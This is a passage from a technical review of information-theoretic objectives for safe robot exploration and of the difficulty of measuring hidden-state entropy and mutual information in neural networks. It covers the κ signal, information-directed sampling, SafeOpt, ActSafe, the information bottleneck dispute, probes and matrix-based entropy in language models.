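The dynamics are the rules by which actions change the robot's state, including the effect of a loose wheel. Risk is the expected cost of violating safety constraints. The coefficient κ measures how strongly uncertainty about the state and uncertainty about the dynamics depend on each other. When κ is below a lower threshold, the weight α on information gain is near zero and the robot continues its task. When κ is above an upper threshold, information gain dominates and the robot pauses the task to run diagnostic movements.

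A second version replaces the risk penalty with a limit on risk that tightens as κ rises. This can conflict with the rising weight on information. If the only informative manoeuvre is a hazardous swerve, high uncertainty raises the reward for swerving while the tighter limit rules it out. Banerjee and Goan allow for a safe "limp mode" under high uncertainty, but they leave open how the limit should depend on κ.

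Their evidence for the trap comes from Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot. They trained an agent under normal conditions, then hid some of its sensors, changed its dynamics (for example, by delaying its actions or making its torso heavier), or did both. In one severe case, hidden sensors alone reduced performance by 19% and changed dynamics alone by 27%, but together they reduced it by 77%. That is more than the sum of the two losses, 46%, and more than the 41% expected if each problem removed its share of whatever performance the other left.

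That case was unusual. The combined loss exceeded the sum by more than 5% of normal performance in only about 13% of the 120 configurations, although the excess reached 52% in one of them. The excess passed 5% in about 23% of the configurations with a delay and 9% of those without. The two problems can therefore make each other much worse, but in this simulator they usually did not. No agent in the experiment optimised the proposed objective, so the results do not show that a weight rising with κ would have kept the robot from falling.

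### What the uncertainty signal measures

The proposal depends on measuring κ. Banerjee and Goan define it as the mutual information between the state s and the dynamics θ under the robot's current beliefs:

κ = I(s;θ) = H(s) + H(θ) − H(s,θ)

Computing this requires the full joint belief about s and θ, which is impractical for a real robot. Banerjee and Goan therefore use H(s) + H(θ) as an upper bound, dropping the joint entropy, H(s,θ), which is the term that reflects entanglement. Suppose the robot is equally likely to be in any of four places, and its wheel is loose with probability 0.5, independently of where it is. The mutual information is zero, but the sum is 3 bits. Now suppose there are only two possible places, and the robot is in the first if the wheel is loose and in the second if it is sound. The mutual information rises to 1 bit, while the sum *falls* to 2. Banerjee and Goan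 accept that the sum overestimates κ, but their argument that the two rise and fall together fails in this example.

For continuous quantities, the sum of the differential entropies is not an upper bound on mutual information, because the sum can be negative and mutual information cannot.

In their experiments, Banerjee and Goan replace H(s) with a score computed from the fraction of sensors they hid and the length of the delay they imposed, which takes the reading further from entropy. A one-step delay adds 0.3 to the reading by formula, and the average reading with a delay alone was 0.33. A warehouse robot would not have these figures if a sensor failed silently or its motors began to lag.

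They use the prediction error of five small neural networks in place of H(θ). They trained the networks on 300 steps of normal walking and then froze them, because networks that kept learning would come to predict the faulty behaviour, and their error would no longer reveal the fault. But the frozen networks still predict the behaviour of a fault-free robot, so their error can stay high even after the robot has identified the exact fault. Probing then cannot lower the error, and α stays high.

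This could make a robot run tests it does not need. Suppose the hazardous wheel test reads "loose", so the robot should stop. A second test would yield 0.211 bits and add another expected loss of 2, but neither result could change the decision. With α fixed at 10, the robot would still swerve again. Banerjee and Goan acknowledge that freezing the networks breaks the feedback loop, and they suggest adding a second set that keeps learning, but their experiments did not include one.

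The signal may still be useful as an alarm. Average readings rose from 0.04 in normal conditions to 0.09 with hidden sensors, 0.33 with a delay and 0.50 with both, and in one run the reading spiked before the robot fell. However, much of this ordering follows from how hidden sensors and delays are scored, and Banerjee and Goan used the same readings to set the two thresholds, 0.2 and 0.5.

### Regret per bit

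Russo and Van Roy (2017), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, remove the need to choose a weight. They consider a system that repeatedly picks from a fixed set of actions without knowing their average rewards. Its regret in a round is the reward of the best action minus the reward of the one it picked. Information-directed sampling sets the probabilities of the next action to minimise

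(expected regret)² / information gain

where the information is about which action is best. Measuring regret in cents instead of dollars, or information in nats instead of bits, multiplies every option's ratio by the same factor and leaves the choice unchanged.

The ratio automatically sets an exchange rate between regret and information. The probabilities that minimise it also minimise expected regret − α × information gain, where α is half the expected regret divided by the information gain. For the wheel, a robot that knew the truth would lose 2.5 on average. Stopping therefore has a regret of 2.5 and yields no information, while running the hazardous test and acting on the result has a regret of 3 and yields 0.531 bits. The ratio favours the test, with an implied α of 2.8. The test is the right choice if the robot will face the same decision at least once more, but not otherwise. The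 ratio does not account for how many rounds remain because Russo and Van Roy designed it for long runs.

They prove a bound on total regret over T rounds:

expected total regret ≤ √(Ψ × H(A*) × T)

Here Ψ is the average value of the ratio and H(A*) is the system's initial entropy about the best action, A*. The proof is short. By the definition of the ratio, the expected regret in round t is √(Ψₜgₜ), where gₜ is the information gain. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the total:

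Σ √(Ψₜgₜ) ≤ √(Σ Ψₜ) × √(Σ gₜ)

The first sum on the right is T times the average ratio. The second is the total information the system gains about the best action, which on average cannot exceed the initial entropy. Multiplying their square roots gives the bound.

If rewards lie within a range of 1, information-directed sampling keeps the information ratio Ψ at or below half the number of actions. With ten actions, all equally likely to be the best, the entropy of the best action, H(A*), is 2.3 nats, and the bound on expected regret over 1,000 rounds is 107, or 0.11 per round. Over 10,000 rounds it is 339, or 0.03 per round. If the system starts out 90% sure which action is best, with the remaining probability spread evenly over the others, the bound for 1,000 rounds falls to 52.

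In one of their examples, an action that is never the best reveals which one is. There are 100 ordinary buttons, one of which gives a reward of 1 while the others give nothing. An extra button gives a reward of 1/(2θ), where θ is the number of the winning button. This reward is at most 0.5, but a single press reveals θ. Two standard methods, upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling, try only actions that might be the best, so they press the ordinary buttons one by one and make about 50 mistakes on average. The extra button has a ratio of 0.21, compared with 17.5 for an ordinary button, so information-directed sampling presses the extra button once and the winning button every time after that.

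Counting only information about the best action also prevents wasteful exploration that weighted sums allow. In another example from Russo and Van Roy, a shop displays any selection of its products to a customer, who picks the best one on display. The customer's favourite is worth 1, the second choice 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. Displaying everything is always best, but a system with a bonus for learning the customer's full ranking will hide the favourite to discover the second choice, then hide both to discover the third. With 1,000 products, their stopping condition implies that this lasts for two rounds at a weight of 0.1 per nat and 852 rounds at a weight of 0.2.

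*Asymptotically Optimal Information-Directed Sampling* (Kirschner, Lattimore and colleagues, 2020) connects the ratio to constraints in problems where the average reward is a linear function of an action's known features. In the long run, the best a system can do in these problems is minimise its regret subject to collecting enough evidence to rule out every rival to the best action. A standard method attaches a weight to this constraint and adjusts the weight as evidence arrives. Kirschner and colleagues show that, with a suitable measure of information, using the ratio to choose actions makes these adjustments automatically. Their version eventually matches the lowest rate of regret achievable by any method that learns reliably on all problems of this kind. The proof assumes that rewards are linear and that there is a single best action.

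All these guarantees treat losses as recoverable. Total regret adds the loss from a collision in one round to the losses from slightly slow routes in the others, as if enough good rounds could make up for the collision. If a collision counts as a loss of 1, a bound of 107 allows about a hundred collisions in 1,000 rounds. If one outcome is a million times worse than the ordinary range of rewards, the bound is also a million times higher. The theory also assumes that the same actions remain available in every round, which is false for a robot that can destroy itself.

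### Information inside a safe set

When some losses are unacceptable, engineers can limit harm with a constraint and seek information only among options that satisfy it. Safe Bayesian optimisation does this when tuning machine settings, such as those of a robot's controller. A statistical model predicts the performance of each untried setting, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. A setting is safe if its true performance is above a chosen threshold.

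The best-known algorithm, SafeOpt (2015), starts from a few settings known to be safe and adds others only when a pessimistic estimate, μ − βσ, clears the threshold. Within this safe set, it identifies settings that might be the best and settings whose trial might enlarge the set (*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, 2025). It then tries the setting from these two groups that would most reduce its uncertainty (*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, 2026). The entropy of a normal distribution rises with σ, so the setting with the largest σ also has the highest entropy.

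Suppose the threshold is zero and β is 2. A setting with μ = 3 and σ = 1 has a pessimistic estimate of 1, so the algorithm may try it. A setting with μ = 4 and σ = 2.5 is better on average, and the system would learn more from it, but its estimate is −1, so the algorithm may not try it. If trying the first setting reduces σ for the second to 1.5, the second setting's estimate rises to 1 and the algorithm may try it too.

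Under a constraint, information is therefore valuable because it makes more actions permissible. Suppose the warehouse robot may drive only if the probability of a loose wheel is below 1%. If the errors of the harmless, 90%-accurate test are independent, one "sound" reading leaves that probability at 10%, a second at 1.2% and a third at 0.14%. The robot needs three "sound" readings before it may drive, while a robot minimising expected loss would drive after the first.

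SafeOpt guarantees, with a probability the user chooses, that every trial in the run is safe. The guarantee holds only if β is large enough for the function in question, and Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that this condition is not met in practice. As far as they know, every earlier implementation used a rule of thumb for β, usually 2, which voids the guarantee. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) also reports that most practical applications set β to a constant such as 2 or 3.

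A valid β requires an upper bound on the unknown function's norm, a mathematical measure of its size and roughness. According to Fiedler and colleagues, engineers currently have no way to derive such a bound from what they usually know about a machine. In their simulations, a bound that was too low led to significant safety violations. Their longer paper, *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), adds that a bound that is too high can leave the algorithm with nothing new that it is allowed to try.

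Their alternative needs only a limit on the measurement noise and a limit on how fast performance can change from one setting to the next. For example, if a setting scores 5, the noise is at most 1, and performance can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance, then every setting within 2 units performs at zero or better. β then affects the search but not its safety. Engineers can sometimes get the limit on the rate of change from physics or a good simulator, but if it is wrong, this guarantee fails as well. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) instead estimates the norm from data and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe with high probability.

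Safe Bayesian optimisation also depends on its starting point. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) notes that a poorly chosen initial set can limit the search to the best setting nearby, because the algorithm can reach other settings only through safe steps.

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach from a few settings to whole policies. The system learns a model of how its environment responds to actions and estimates how uncertain that model is. It permits a policy if the policy's expected total cost stays within a limit under every model that is plausible given the data. It then chooses a permitted policy that leads through situations where its model is most uncertain. The resulting data rule out some models, which usually lets the system permit more policies. After a fixed number of episodes, the system switches to maximising its task reward.

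With high probability, every episode uses a safe policy, and the final policy is close to the best one the system can reach safely. "Safe" here describes a policy's *expected* cost, so if a collision has a cost of 1 and d is 0.1, a thousand safe episodes could include about a hundred collisions. The proof assumes smooth dynamics, normally distributed noise, a starting set of safe policies and a bound on the same kind of norm that Fiedler and colleagues consider unobtainable. The number of exploratory episodes it requires grows with at least the sixth power of their length, so doubling the length multiplies the number by at least 64.

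As and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart, using models close to the theory. During ten episodes of learning, it did nothing that counted as unsafe. A version that ignored the model's uncertainty did behave unsafely, but ended with a higher reward. For robots that navigate by camera, they replaced the set of plausible models with a small group of neural networks. The method broke the safety constraint much less than competing methods did. Because untrained networks give the system no basis for judging safety, they first let it practise for 200,000 steps without penalising unsafe behaviour. A real deployment would need a place where the system could do this without hurting anyone.

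Banerjee and Goan cite ActSafe in support of their proposal, but ActSafe treats uncertainty differently. Their weighted objective lets enough expected information outweigh any finite risk, whereas ActSafe shrinks the set of permitted policies as uncertainty grows and excludes any policy outside that set, however much information it would provide.

### Limits on the loss of particular groups

Tran constrains training so that each update should make progress on the task, lower a proxy for the entropy of the hidden states at a requested rate, and keep each protected group's average loss below a cap. An authorized person sets the caps.

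Without caps, the task loss and the entropy proxy can both improve while one group's loss gets worse. Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, whose best value is 1 for one person in ten and 0 for everyone else, and each person's loss is half the squared error. Moving θ from 0.5 to 0.1 lowers the average loss from 0.125 to 0.045 and also lowers the entropy proxy, but it raises the minority's loss from 0.125 to 0.405.

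Tran also shows when no weight on the entropy term can satisfy the user's requests. Let a and c be the squared lengths of the gradients of the task loss and the entropy proxy, respectively, and let b be the inner product of the two gradients, which is negative if they conflict. With a weight β on the entropy term, the task loss falls at the rate a + βb and the proxy at the rate b + βc. Suppose a and c are both 1, and the user requires at least half the task progress made at β = 0 and no increase in the proxy. If b is −0.5, any β between 0.5 and 1 works. If b is −0.8, no β works, because it would have to be at least 0.8 and at most 0.625. A weighted sum would still produce an update, but it would violate at least one of the requests. Tran's method reports the conflict, then either keeps the old parameters or relaxes the entropy request, according to a rule that the user sets in advance.

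The main experiment compared nine training methods in 288 runs on two small datasets, handwritten digits and breast tumour measurements. After some initial training, Tran continued half the runs with 95% of the weight on one group of classes, such as the odd or the even digits, and 5% on the other. Each group's loss on a set of control examples could rise by at most 2% plus 0.005. The table gives average results for the digits under the 95/5 weighting.

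| Method | Held-out loss of the neglected group | Entropy proxy relative to its starting value | Updates that exceeded a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.625 | 1.07 | 100% |
| Fixed weight on compression | 2.004 | 0.47 | 100% |
| Caps only | 0.364 | 1.10 | 0% |
| Caps and a weight on compression | 0.380 | 0.94 | 0% |
| Caps and a required rate of compression | 0.395 | 0.85 | 0% |

The caps protected the neglected group, but compression raised its loss. Requiring a rate of compression, rather than only weighting compression, also raised the overall loss on held-out digits by about 0.006. When both groups of digits had equal weight, the loss was 0.195 with required compression and 0.173 with ordinary training. The requirement made no difference on the tumour data with the 95/5 weighting.

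Tran also tried six fixed weights, from a hundredth of the original to three times the original. At a hundredth, the neglected group's loss was 0.629, almost the same as with no compression. But for the digits under the 95/5 weighting, every update broke a cap at all six weights and at a weight of zero. The task objective itself was harming the group, so no weight on the entropy term could replace the cap.

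None of the 288 runs involved an impossible request, but a separate set of 48 runs tested whether the method could detect one. When Tran counted only compression that affected the network's predictions, the requested rate could not be reached at any update on the digits or at 97% of updates on the tumour data. Without that condition, every request was feasible, because these networks could shrink their activations without changing their predictions.

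The caps in the main experiment applied only to control examples that training reused at every update. Staying under the caps does not guarantee a low loss for the same groups on new data. Tran's theorems provide that guarantee only with fresh samples and known limits on how sharply the network's outputs can change. The method also protects only the groups and losses that someone has specified.

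## Why the conditional entropy of hidden states is hard to measure

An objective can include an entropy term only if a program can compute it. The entropy of a belief about a wheel or of a classifier's output probabilities is easy to compute, but the entropy of a network's hidden states is not. Two conditional entropies matter here. H(Z|X) is the uncertainty about the hidden state Z (the T of the information bottleneck) given the input X. H(Y|Z) is the uncertainty about a target Y, such as the state of the wheel, given the hidden state. Risk, meaning expected loss, appears here only as the loss of a model that predicts Y from Z.

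In most networks, the same input always produces the same activations, so H(Z|X) is either zero or minus infinity. This is true even of a language model that picks its next word at random, because it computes its hidden states deterministically from the words so far. If Z is discrete, H(Z|X) is zero and I(X;Z) equals H(Z). If Z is continuous, all the probability for a given input sits at a single point. A variable spread evenly over a width w has a differential entropy of log₂ w, which falls without limit as w shrinks to zero, so the conditional entropy is minus infinity. *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2019) explains that subtracting minus infinity from a finite h(Z) makes I(X;Z) infinite.

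Computers store activations with finite precision, so the mutual information I(X;Z) between the input X and the hidden state Z is finite, but this makes it no more useful as a measure of learning. If each of 4,096 equally likely inputs produces a different hidden state, I(X;Z) is 12 bits regardless of what the network has learned. When Saxe and colleagues computed I(X;Z) at full machine precision, it stayed at 12 bits in most layers throughout training.

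To get an entropy value that changes, researchers have to coarsen the activations, usually by sorting them into bins. In the same network, an activation spread evenly between −1 and 1 has an entropy of 4.9 bits with 30 bins, 6.6 bits with 100 bins, and 32 bits with about 4 billion bins, which is roughly the resolution of a 32-bit number.

### The dispute over compression

The choice of bins is central to the dispute over whether training compresses hidden states. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) trained small networks on an artificial task with 4,096 possible inputs. The layers had between 2 and 12 neurons, and most used the tanh function, which maps any number to between −1 and 1. They sorted each activation into 30 bins and calculated the information from the binned values. Information about the label rose quickly, and then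 information about the input fell slowly for most of the training. They attributed the fall to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which updates a network on small random batches of data, and believed that this compression largely explained why deep networks do not overfit.

Saxe and colleagues reproduced this result with the original code. They then replaced tanh with ReLU, a more common function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and the compression disappeared. To see why, suppose a single neuron's input is −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the neuron multiplies it by a weight before applying tanh or ReLU. The bins are 1/15 wide, as in the original experiment.

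| Weight | Activations with tanh | Binned information with tanh | Binned information with ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | ±0.01, ±0.02 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 1 | ±0.76, ±0.96 | 2 bits | 1.5 bits |
| 3 | ±0.995, ±0.99999 | 1 bit | 1.5 bits |

The tanh neuron produces four different activations at every weight, so the true information is always 2 bits. Weights usually grow during training, which pushes the activations towards −1 and 1, and activations near the same limit share a bin. The binned information therefore rises and then falls. ReLU maps both negative inputs to 0 at every weight, so its true information is always 1.5 bits. Large weights do not reduce its binned information.

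Changing the bins can also remove the effect. When Saxe and colleagues spaced them evenly along each neuron's input instead of its output, most layers of the same tanh network showed no compression. They also found compression when they trained on all the data at once, which rules out random batches as the main cause, and some of their networks performed well on new data without compressing. Consistent with the idea behind the bottleneck, when part of the input was irrelevant to the task, the hidden states lost information about that part, even though their total information about the input could increase.

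Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, added random noise to every hidden neuron, both in training and in use, so that I(X;Z) was finite and depended on what the network had learned. A classifier of handwritten digits averaged 50 errors in 10,000 without noise, 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and 2,200 with noise of standard deviation 0.5.

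A noisy version of the original tanh network did compress, because inputs from the same class produced increasingly similar activations until the noise made them indistinguishable. Goldfeld and colleagues showed that the binned figures from deterministic networks track the same clustering, so the earlier experiments had measured clustering rather than mutual information. They also found compression in a linear network and in one with a "leaky" ReLU, neither of which flattens out at large values as tanh does. They agreed with Saxe and colleagues that networks can generalise without compression. When they constrained the weights, compression almost disappeared, but test accuracy rose from 97% to 98% and the test loss no longer increased late in training.

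Later work has not produced a simple rule. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes studies in which compression comes earlier or later depending on the network's initial parameters. In *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023), Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues proved that controlling the bottleneck is one way to control the error on new data. This result is compatible with the evidence that some networks generalise well without compressing.

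### Shrinking activations without losing information

Because differential entropy depends on the unit of measurement, it also depends on the scale of the activations. For a one-dimensional activation and a positive number a,

h(aZ) = h(Z) + ln a

in nats. Halving every activation in a layer of 1,000 neurons lowers its differential entropy by 1,000 bits. If the next layer doubles its weights, every prediction stays the same. A penalty on differential entropy therefore has no minimum, and a network can keep reducing it without discarding any information.

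Calculating the entropy as if the activations contained a fixed amount of noise keeps the penalty from going below zero, but a network can still lower the penalty by shrinking its activations. Tran's entropy proxy has this form, and shrinking the activations can reduce it to zero if a linear layer follows. Tran also shows that an engineer who changes the units of the activations must change the units of the noise to match. This keeps measurements consistent, but the noise in the penalty stays fixed when a network shrinks its activations.

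If the noise is really present in the network, shrinking the activations makes the predictions worse, because when the next layer doubles its weights to compensate, it also doubles the noise that reaches the output. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) therefore stresses that the noise must be intrinsic, with the network trained on its own noisy activations.

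No layer can contain more information about the input than the layer that feeds it, but estimates can break this rule when the noise or binning exists only in the analysis. If the tanh neuron with a weight of 0.01 feeds a second tanh neuron with a weight of 100, the second neuron's activations are about ±0.76 and ±0.96, and the binned information rises from 1 bit to 2. Saxe and colleagues warn that estimates of this kind need not obey the rule.

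### The log-determinant bound

Real noise makes I(X;Z) meaningful, but estimating it can still require many samples. The error bound that Goldfeld and colleagues proved for their estimator grows exponentially with the number of neurons. For one of their small networks, guaranteeing an error of at most about 0.8 nats would have taken 4 billion samples. They used 4 million, after checking that more samples did not change the results.

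An upper bound is much cheaper because it needs only the covariance matrix C of the activations, which records how much they vary and how they vary together. If the noise ξ is normally distributed and independent, with variance v in every direction, then

I(X; Z + ξ) ≤ ½ ln det(1 + C/v) = ½ Σ ln(1 + λⱼ/v)

where det is the determinant, the 1 inside it stands for the identity matrix, and the λⱼ are the eigenvalues of C, the variances along its main directions.

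For a known input, only the noise is uncertain, so the conditional entropy of the noisy activations is ½ ln det(2πe v·1). When the input is unknown, the activations have covariance C + v·1. A normal distribution has the highest entropy for a given covariance, so the entropy of the activations is at most ½ ln det(2πe(C + v·1)). Subtracting the conditional entropy from this maximum gives the bound and completes the proof.

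Two independent activations with variances 3 and 15 times that of the noise can carry at most 1 + 2 = 3 bits. This bound can be far too high when the activations are not normally distributed. An activation that is −1 or 1 with equal probability can carry at most 1 bit, but the bound is 3.3 bits when the noise has a variance of 0.01.

An upper bound is therefore suitable for a penalty, because a system that brings the bound below 1 bit has ensured that the noisy hidden state carries less than 1 bit about the input. The bound is unsuitable for a reward, since a system could raise it by making its activations larger without adding any information. Tran points out that the guarantee applies to the true covariance. A covariance estimated from a batch of data doesn't guarantee an upper bound, and one estimated from the network's training data needs further checks.

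He also shows that how strongly the penalty affects the hidden states is a poor diagnostic. Each direction's contribution to the squared gradient is proportional to λ/(λ + v)², which is largest when λ equals v and approaches zero when λ is very small or very large. A weak effect may therefore mean that the hidden states have collapsed or that they are very large relative to the assumed noise.

### How much information a sample can prove

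If a system is rewarded for information, the estimate of that information needs to be a *lower* bound, so that the system is not rewarded for information that is not there. A popular way to get a lower bound is to train a second network, called a critic, to distinguish real pairs of X and Z from shuffled pairs. The better the critic does, the more information X and Z must share. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit on every method of this type.

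Suppose a method takes N independent samples and returns a number B that is a valid lower bound on the mutual information at least 99% of the time, *whatever* distribution the samples come from. Then for any distribution and at least 50 samples, with a probability of at least 96%,

B ≤ 2 ln N + 5 nats

With a million samples, one can therefore prove at most about 33 nats (47 bits). Proving 100 nats would take at least 4 × 10²⁰ samples.

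The reason resembles the birthday problem. Suppose a robot's camera takes 1,000 pictures and they are all different. They might come from an endless variety of scenes, or from a fixed collection of 68 million pictures. A sample of 1,000 from such a collection contains a repeat less than 1% of the time, so the lack of repeats doesn't show which case is true. The entropy of the collection is at most 18 nats, and mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of a discrete variable. A method that has to be right in both cases therefore cannot give a value above 18 nats. The size of the largest collection that would rarely produce a repeat grows with the square of the sample size N, and the logarithm of that square is the 2 ln N in the theorem.

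Accurate estimates are still possible under the theorem. A method can avoid the limit by assuming something about the distribution, such as normality, or by giving up the guarantee. The limit also hardly matters when the true information is small.

One widely used critic picks the true partner of an item from K candidates, and its estimate of mutual information cannot exceed ln K. With 128 candidates, the ceiling is 4.85 nats, or 7 bits. This ceiling matters for training because, as *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) argues, it leads to incomplete hidden states. In a video, for example, a network may need to recognise only a few objects to match one frame with the next, and it gains little by representing the others. The paper confirms the problem in experiments and reduces it by replacing KL divergence with a measure that depends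 on the distance between data points. Unlike mutual information, this measure depends on how the designer defines distance.

McAllester and Stratos propose a different estimator. They train one model to predict X alone and another to predict X from Y, then subtract the second model's average log loss from the first's. Each log loss is an upper bound on an entropy, and a finite sample is enough to estimate it well even when the entropy is large. But the difference between the two upper bounds is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information. If the first model's loss is 10 nats too high and the second's is 2 nats too high, the estimate is 8 nats too high.

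On normally distributed data with 106.3 nats of mutual information, their estimator gave 104.2, while the best of six rivals gave 62 and the worst 4.85. This was a favourable test, because they had tuned every method using the correct answer and the data suited their models. The estimate was 54.7 bits for pairs of English and German sentences and −2.6 bits for randomly shuffled pairs. Mutual information cannot be negative, so the second estimate shows the practical effect of the missing guarantee.

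### What a probe can and cannot prove

H(Y|Z) is easier to handle because Y is often simple. If Y is whether the wheel is loose, there is at most 1 bit to find, far below the limits above. The usual tool is a probe, a small model q that predicts Y from the hidden state. Its expected log loss, or cross-entropy, is

E[−log q(Y|Z)] = H(Y|Z) + average KL divergence of P(Y|Z) from q(Y|Z)

KL divergence is never negative, so the loss of *any* probe is an upper bound on H(Y|Z).

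Suppose the wheel is loose half the time and a probe has an average loss of 0.3 bits on 10,000 new examples. If the probe always gives each answer a probability of at least about one in a thousand, its loss on one example is at most 10 bits. By a standard inequality that McAllester and Stratos use, its true average loss is within 0.14 bits of 0.3 with 95% confidence. At most 0.44 bits of the original 1 bit of uncertainty remain, so the hidden state contains at least 0.56 bits of information about the wheel.

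A failed probe proves much less, because the hidden state may contain information that the probe misses. Suppose a hidden state has two activations, each independently −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the wheel is loose exactly when the two are equal. The hidden state determines the answer, so H(Y|Z) is zero. But a linear probe, which adds up weighted activations, cannot get its expected loss below 1 bit, the same as guessing with equal probabilities. A probe that multiplies the two activations gets every answer right. An objective that rewards a network for making a probe fail, perhaps to remove private information from its hidden states, may therefore only teach the network to store the information in a form the probe cannot read.

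A successful probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe recovers. According to *What do your logits know?* (2026), the difference between information being available and being causally used is well established in research on language models.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turn the dependence on the probe into a definition. They choose a family V of permitted predictors, each of which may ignore its input, and define

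H_V(Y|Z) = the lowest expected log loss that any predictor in V can achieve

I_V(Z→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|Z)

where H_V(Y) is the lowest loss without access to Z. If V contains every possible predictor, these are Shannon's conditional entropy and mutual information. With fewer predictors, H_V(Y|Z) can only stay the same or rise.

In the example with two activations, the linearly usable information is zero, although the mutual information is 1 bit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the same gap for any target that a hidden state encodes in a highly nonlinear form. If a later layer multiplies the two activations and passes on the product, 1 bit becomes linearly usable. Processing can therefore increase usable information, even though it can never increase mutual information. Xu and colleagues compare this to decrypting a message. The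 encrypted text determines the plain text for a reader with unlimited computing power, but is almost useless to anyone else.

This makes the measure well suited to layered networks. *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (2025) tracks H_V across the layers of several language models to measure how well each layer's hidden states support a correct answer based on the prompt. If usable information rises from one layer to the next, the later layer has made existing information easier to read.

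Usable information is also much easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues give a guarantee for linear predictors of a continuous target with normally distributed errors. If the hidden states, the targets and the predictor's weights all have a length of at most 1, a million samples give an estimate within 0.035 nats of the true value with 95% confidence, regardless of how many activations the hidden state has.

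However, the result depends on V, so two researchers with different probes can report different amounts of information in the same network. Limiting the predictor's weights also makes the result depend on scale again. If a network's activations become ten times smaller and the predictor's weights cannot grow to compensate, the usable information falls, although the hidden state contains as much information as before.

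### Matrix-based entropy

Many studies of language models use another substitute, matrix-based entropy, which needs neither a target nor a probe. The calculation starts from a set of hidden states, such as one for each token of a prompt, and the dot products between every pair of them. These dot products form a Gram matrix. Dividing its eigenvalues by their sum gives shares pᵢ that add up to 1, and the entropy is

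S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

This measure is one of the Rényi entropies. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) follows earlier work in using it, and interprets a high value as a sign of diverse features and a low value as a possible sign of redundancy. *Layer by Layer* (2025) applies the measure to the layers of language models and compares it to log-determinant entropy, which captures the volume that a set of hidden states occupies.

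The pᵢ are shares of the hidden states' total squared length in different directions, not probabilities. Matrix-based entropy therefore measures how evenly the hidden states spread across those directions. It does not measure uncertainty about any variable, so a change in it does not by itself show that the network has gained or lost information.

Multiplying all the activations by the same number does not change an entropy computed from each direction's share of the variance, which is an advantage over differential entropy, but rescaling only some of them does. If the hidden states spread equally over four directions, the entropy is 2 bits. Multiplying the activations along one direction by 10, and dividing the next layer's weights for that direction by 10, leaves every prediction the same but lowers the entropy to 0.24 bits.

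Something similar happens in real language models, where matrix-based entropy often drops sharply in the middle layers. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) traces the drop to extremely large activations for the first token of the text. It proves that such activations must lower the entropy, and finds the pattern in models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters. For example, 100 tokens whose hidden states have length 1 and point in perpendicular directions have an entropy of 6.6 bits. Adding one more token, whose hidden state has length 100 and is perpendicular to the rest, reduces the entropy to 0.15 bits, even though the other 100 hidden states have not changed.

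The result also depends on whether the researcher first subtracts the average hidden state. Adding the same large vector to every hidden state lowers the uncentred entropy but doesn't change the centred entropy. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) tracks measures of "effective rank", the exponential of a similar entropy, and reports both centred and uncentred values wherever they differ materially.

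*Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) examined 108 small language models and found that effective rank was "predictive but not deterministic" of task performance. The study measured the effective rank of the weight matrix that turns the last hidden state into scores for each possible next token, so its finding does not directly apply to the entropy of hidden states.

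### Tests on language models

Testing an estimator requires a known right answer, which hidden states rarely provide. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to construct such a case with the language model Llama 3.2-1B. The model's input is a sequence of r tokens, each picked at random from two options, so it has an entropy of r bits. The hidden state depends only on the input, so its entropy is at most r bits. The paper's estimator behaved as expected, but an estimate below r could be either an error or a real loss of information. The paper concludes that such hidden states are a weak benchmark.

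Another approach is to compress the hidden states first. *Neural Mutual Information Estimation with Vector Copulas* (2025) compressed 4,000 pairs of language-model embeddings of film reviews to 16 numbers per embedding, then estimated the information they shared. Compression can only remove information, so an estimate made afterwards may miss some of it, but the paper found the compression nearly lossless. Its new method did about as well as existing critic-based estimators in this test, where the true shared information was low.

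Discrete codes avoid infinite entropies but introduce a bias. In a finite sample, small chance correlations make unrelated variables appear to share information. For two variables with 100 possible values each and 100,000 samples, the excess is about 0.05 nats, and it grows in proportion to the number of possible value pairs. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) corrects for this bias in most of its estimates and compares them with a second estimator that has a guaranteed limit on its error.

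*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) compared estimators based on nearest neighbours, critics and generative models, using artificial data and real images with known mutual information. Each type beat the others in some conditions. Obstacles included numerical instability, sensitivity to small amounts of added noise, and the number of samples needed, which grows exponentially with the amount of information.

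These problems can change a scientific conclusion. In *When Can You Trust Neural Critics?*, Rahimimovassagh, Karwowski and Yousefi (2026) re-examined their own study of ESM-2, a language model trained on protein sequences. They had asked whether its later layers lose more information about interactions among three or four mutations than about the effects of one or two. The first run gave a difference of −0.107, which suggested that they do. A second run with the same code, data and random seeds gave −0.017, and other reasonable ways of shuffling the pairs gave −0.011 to +0.015.

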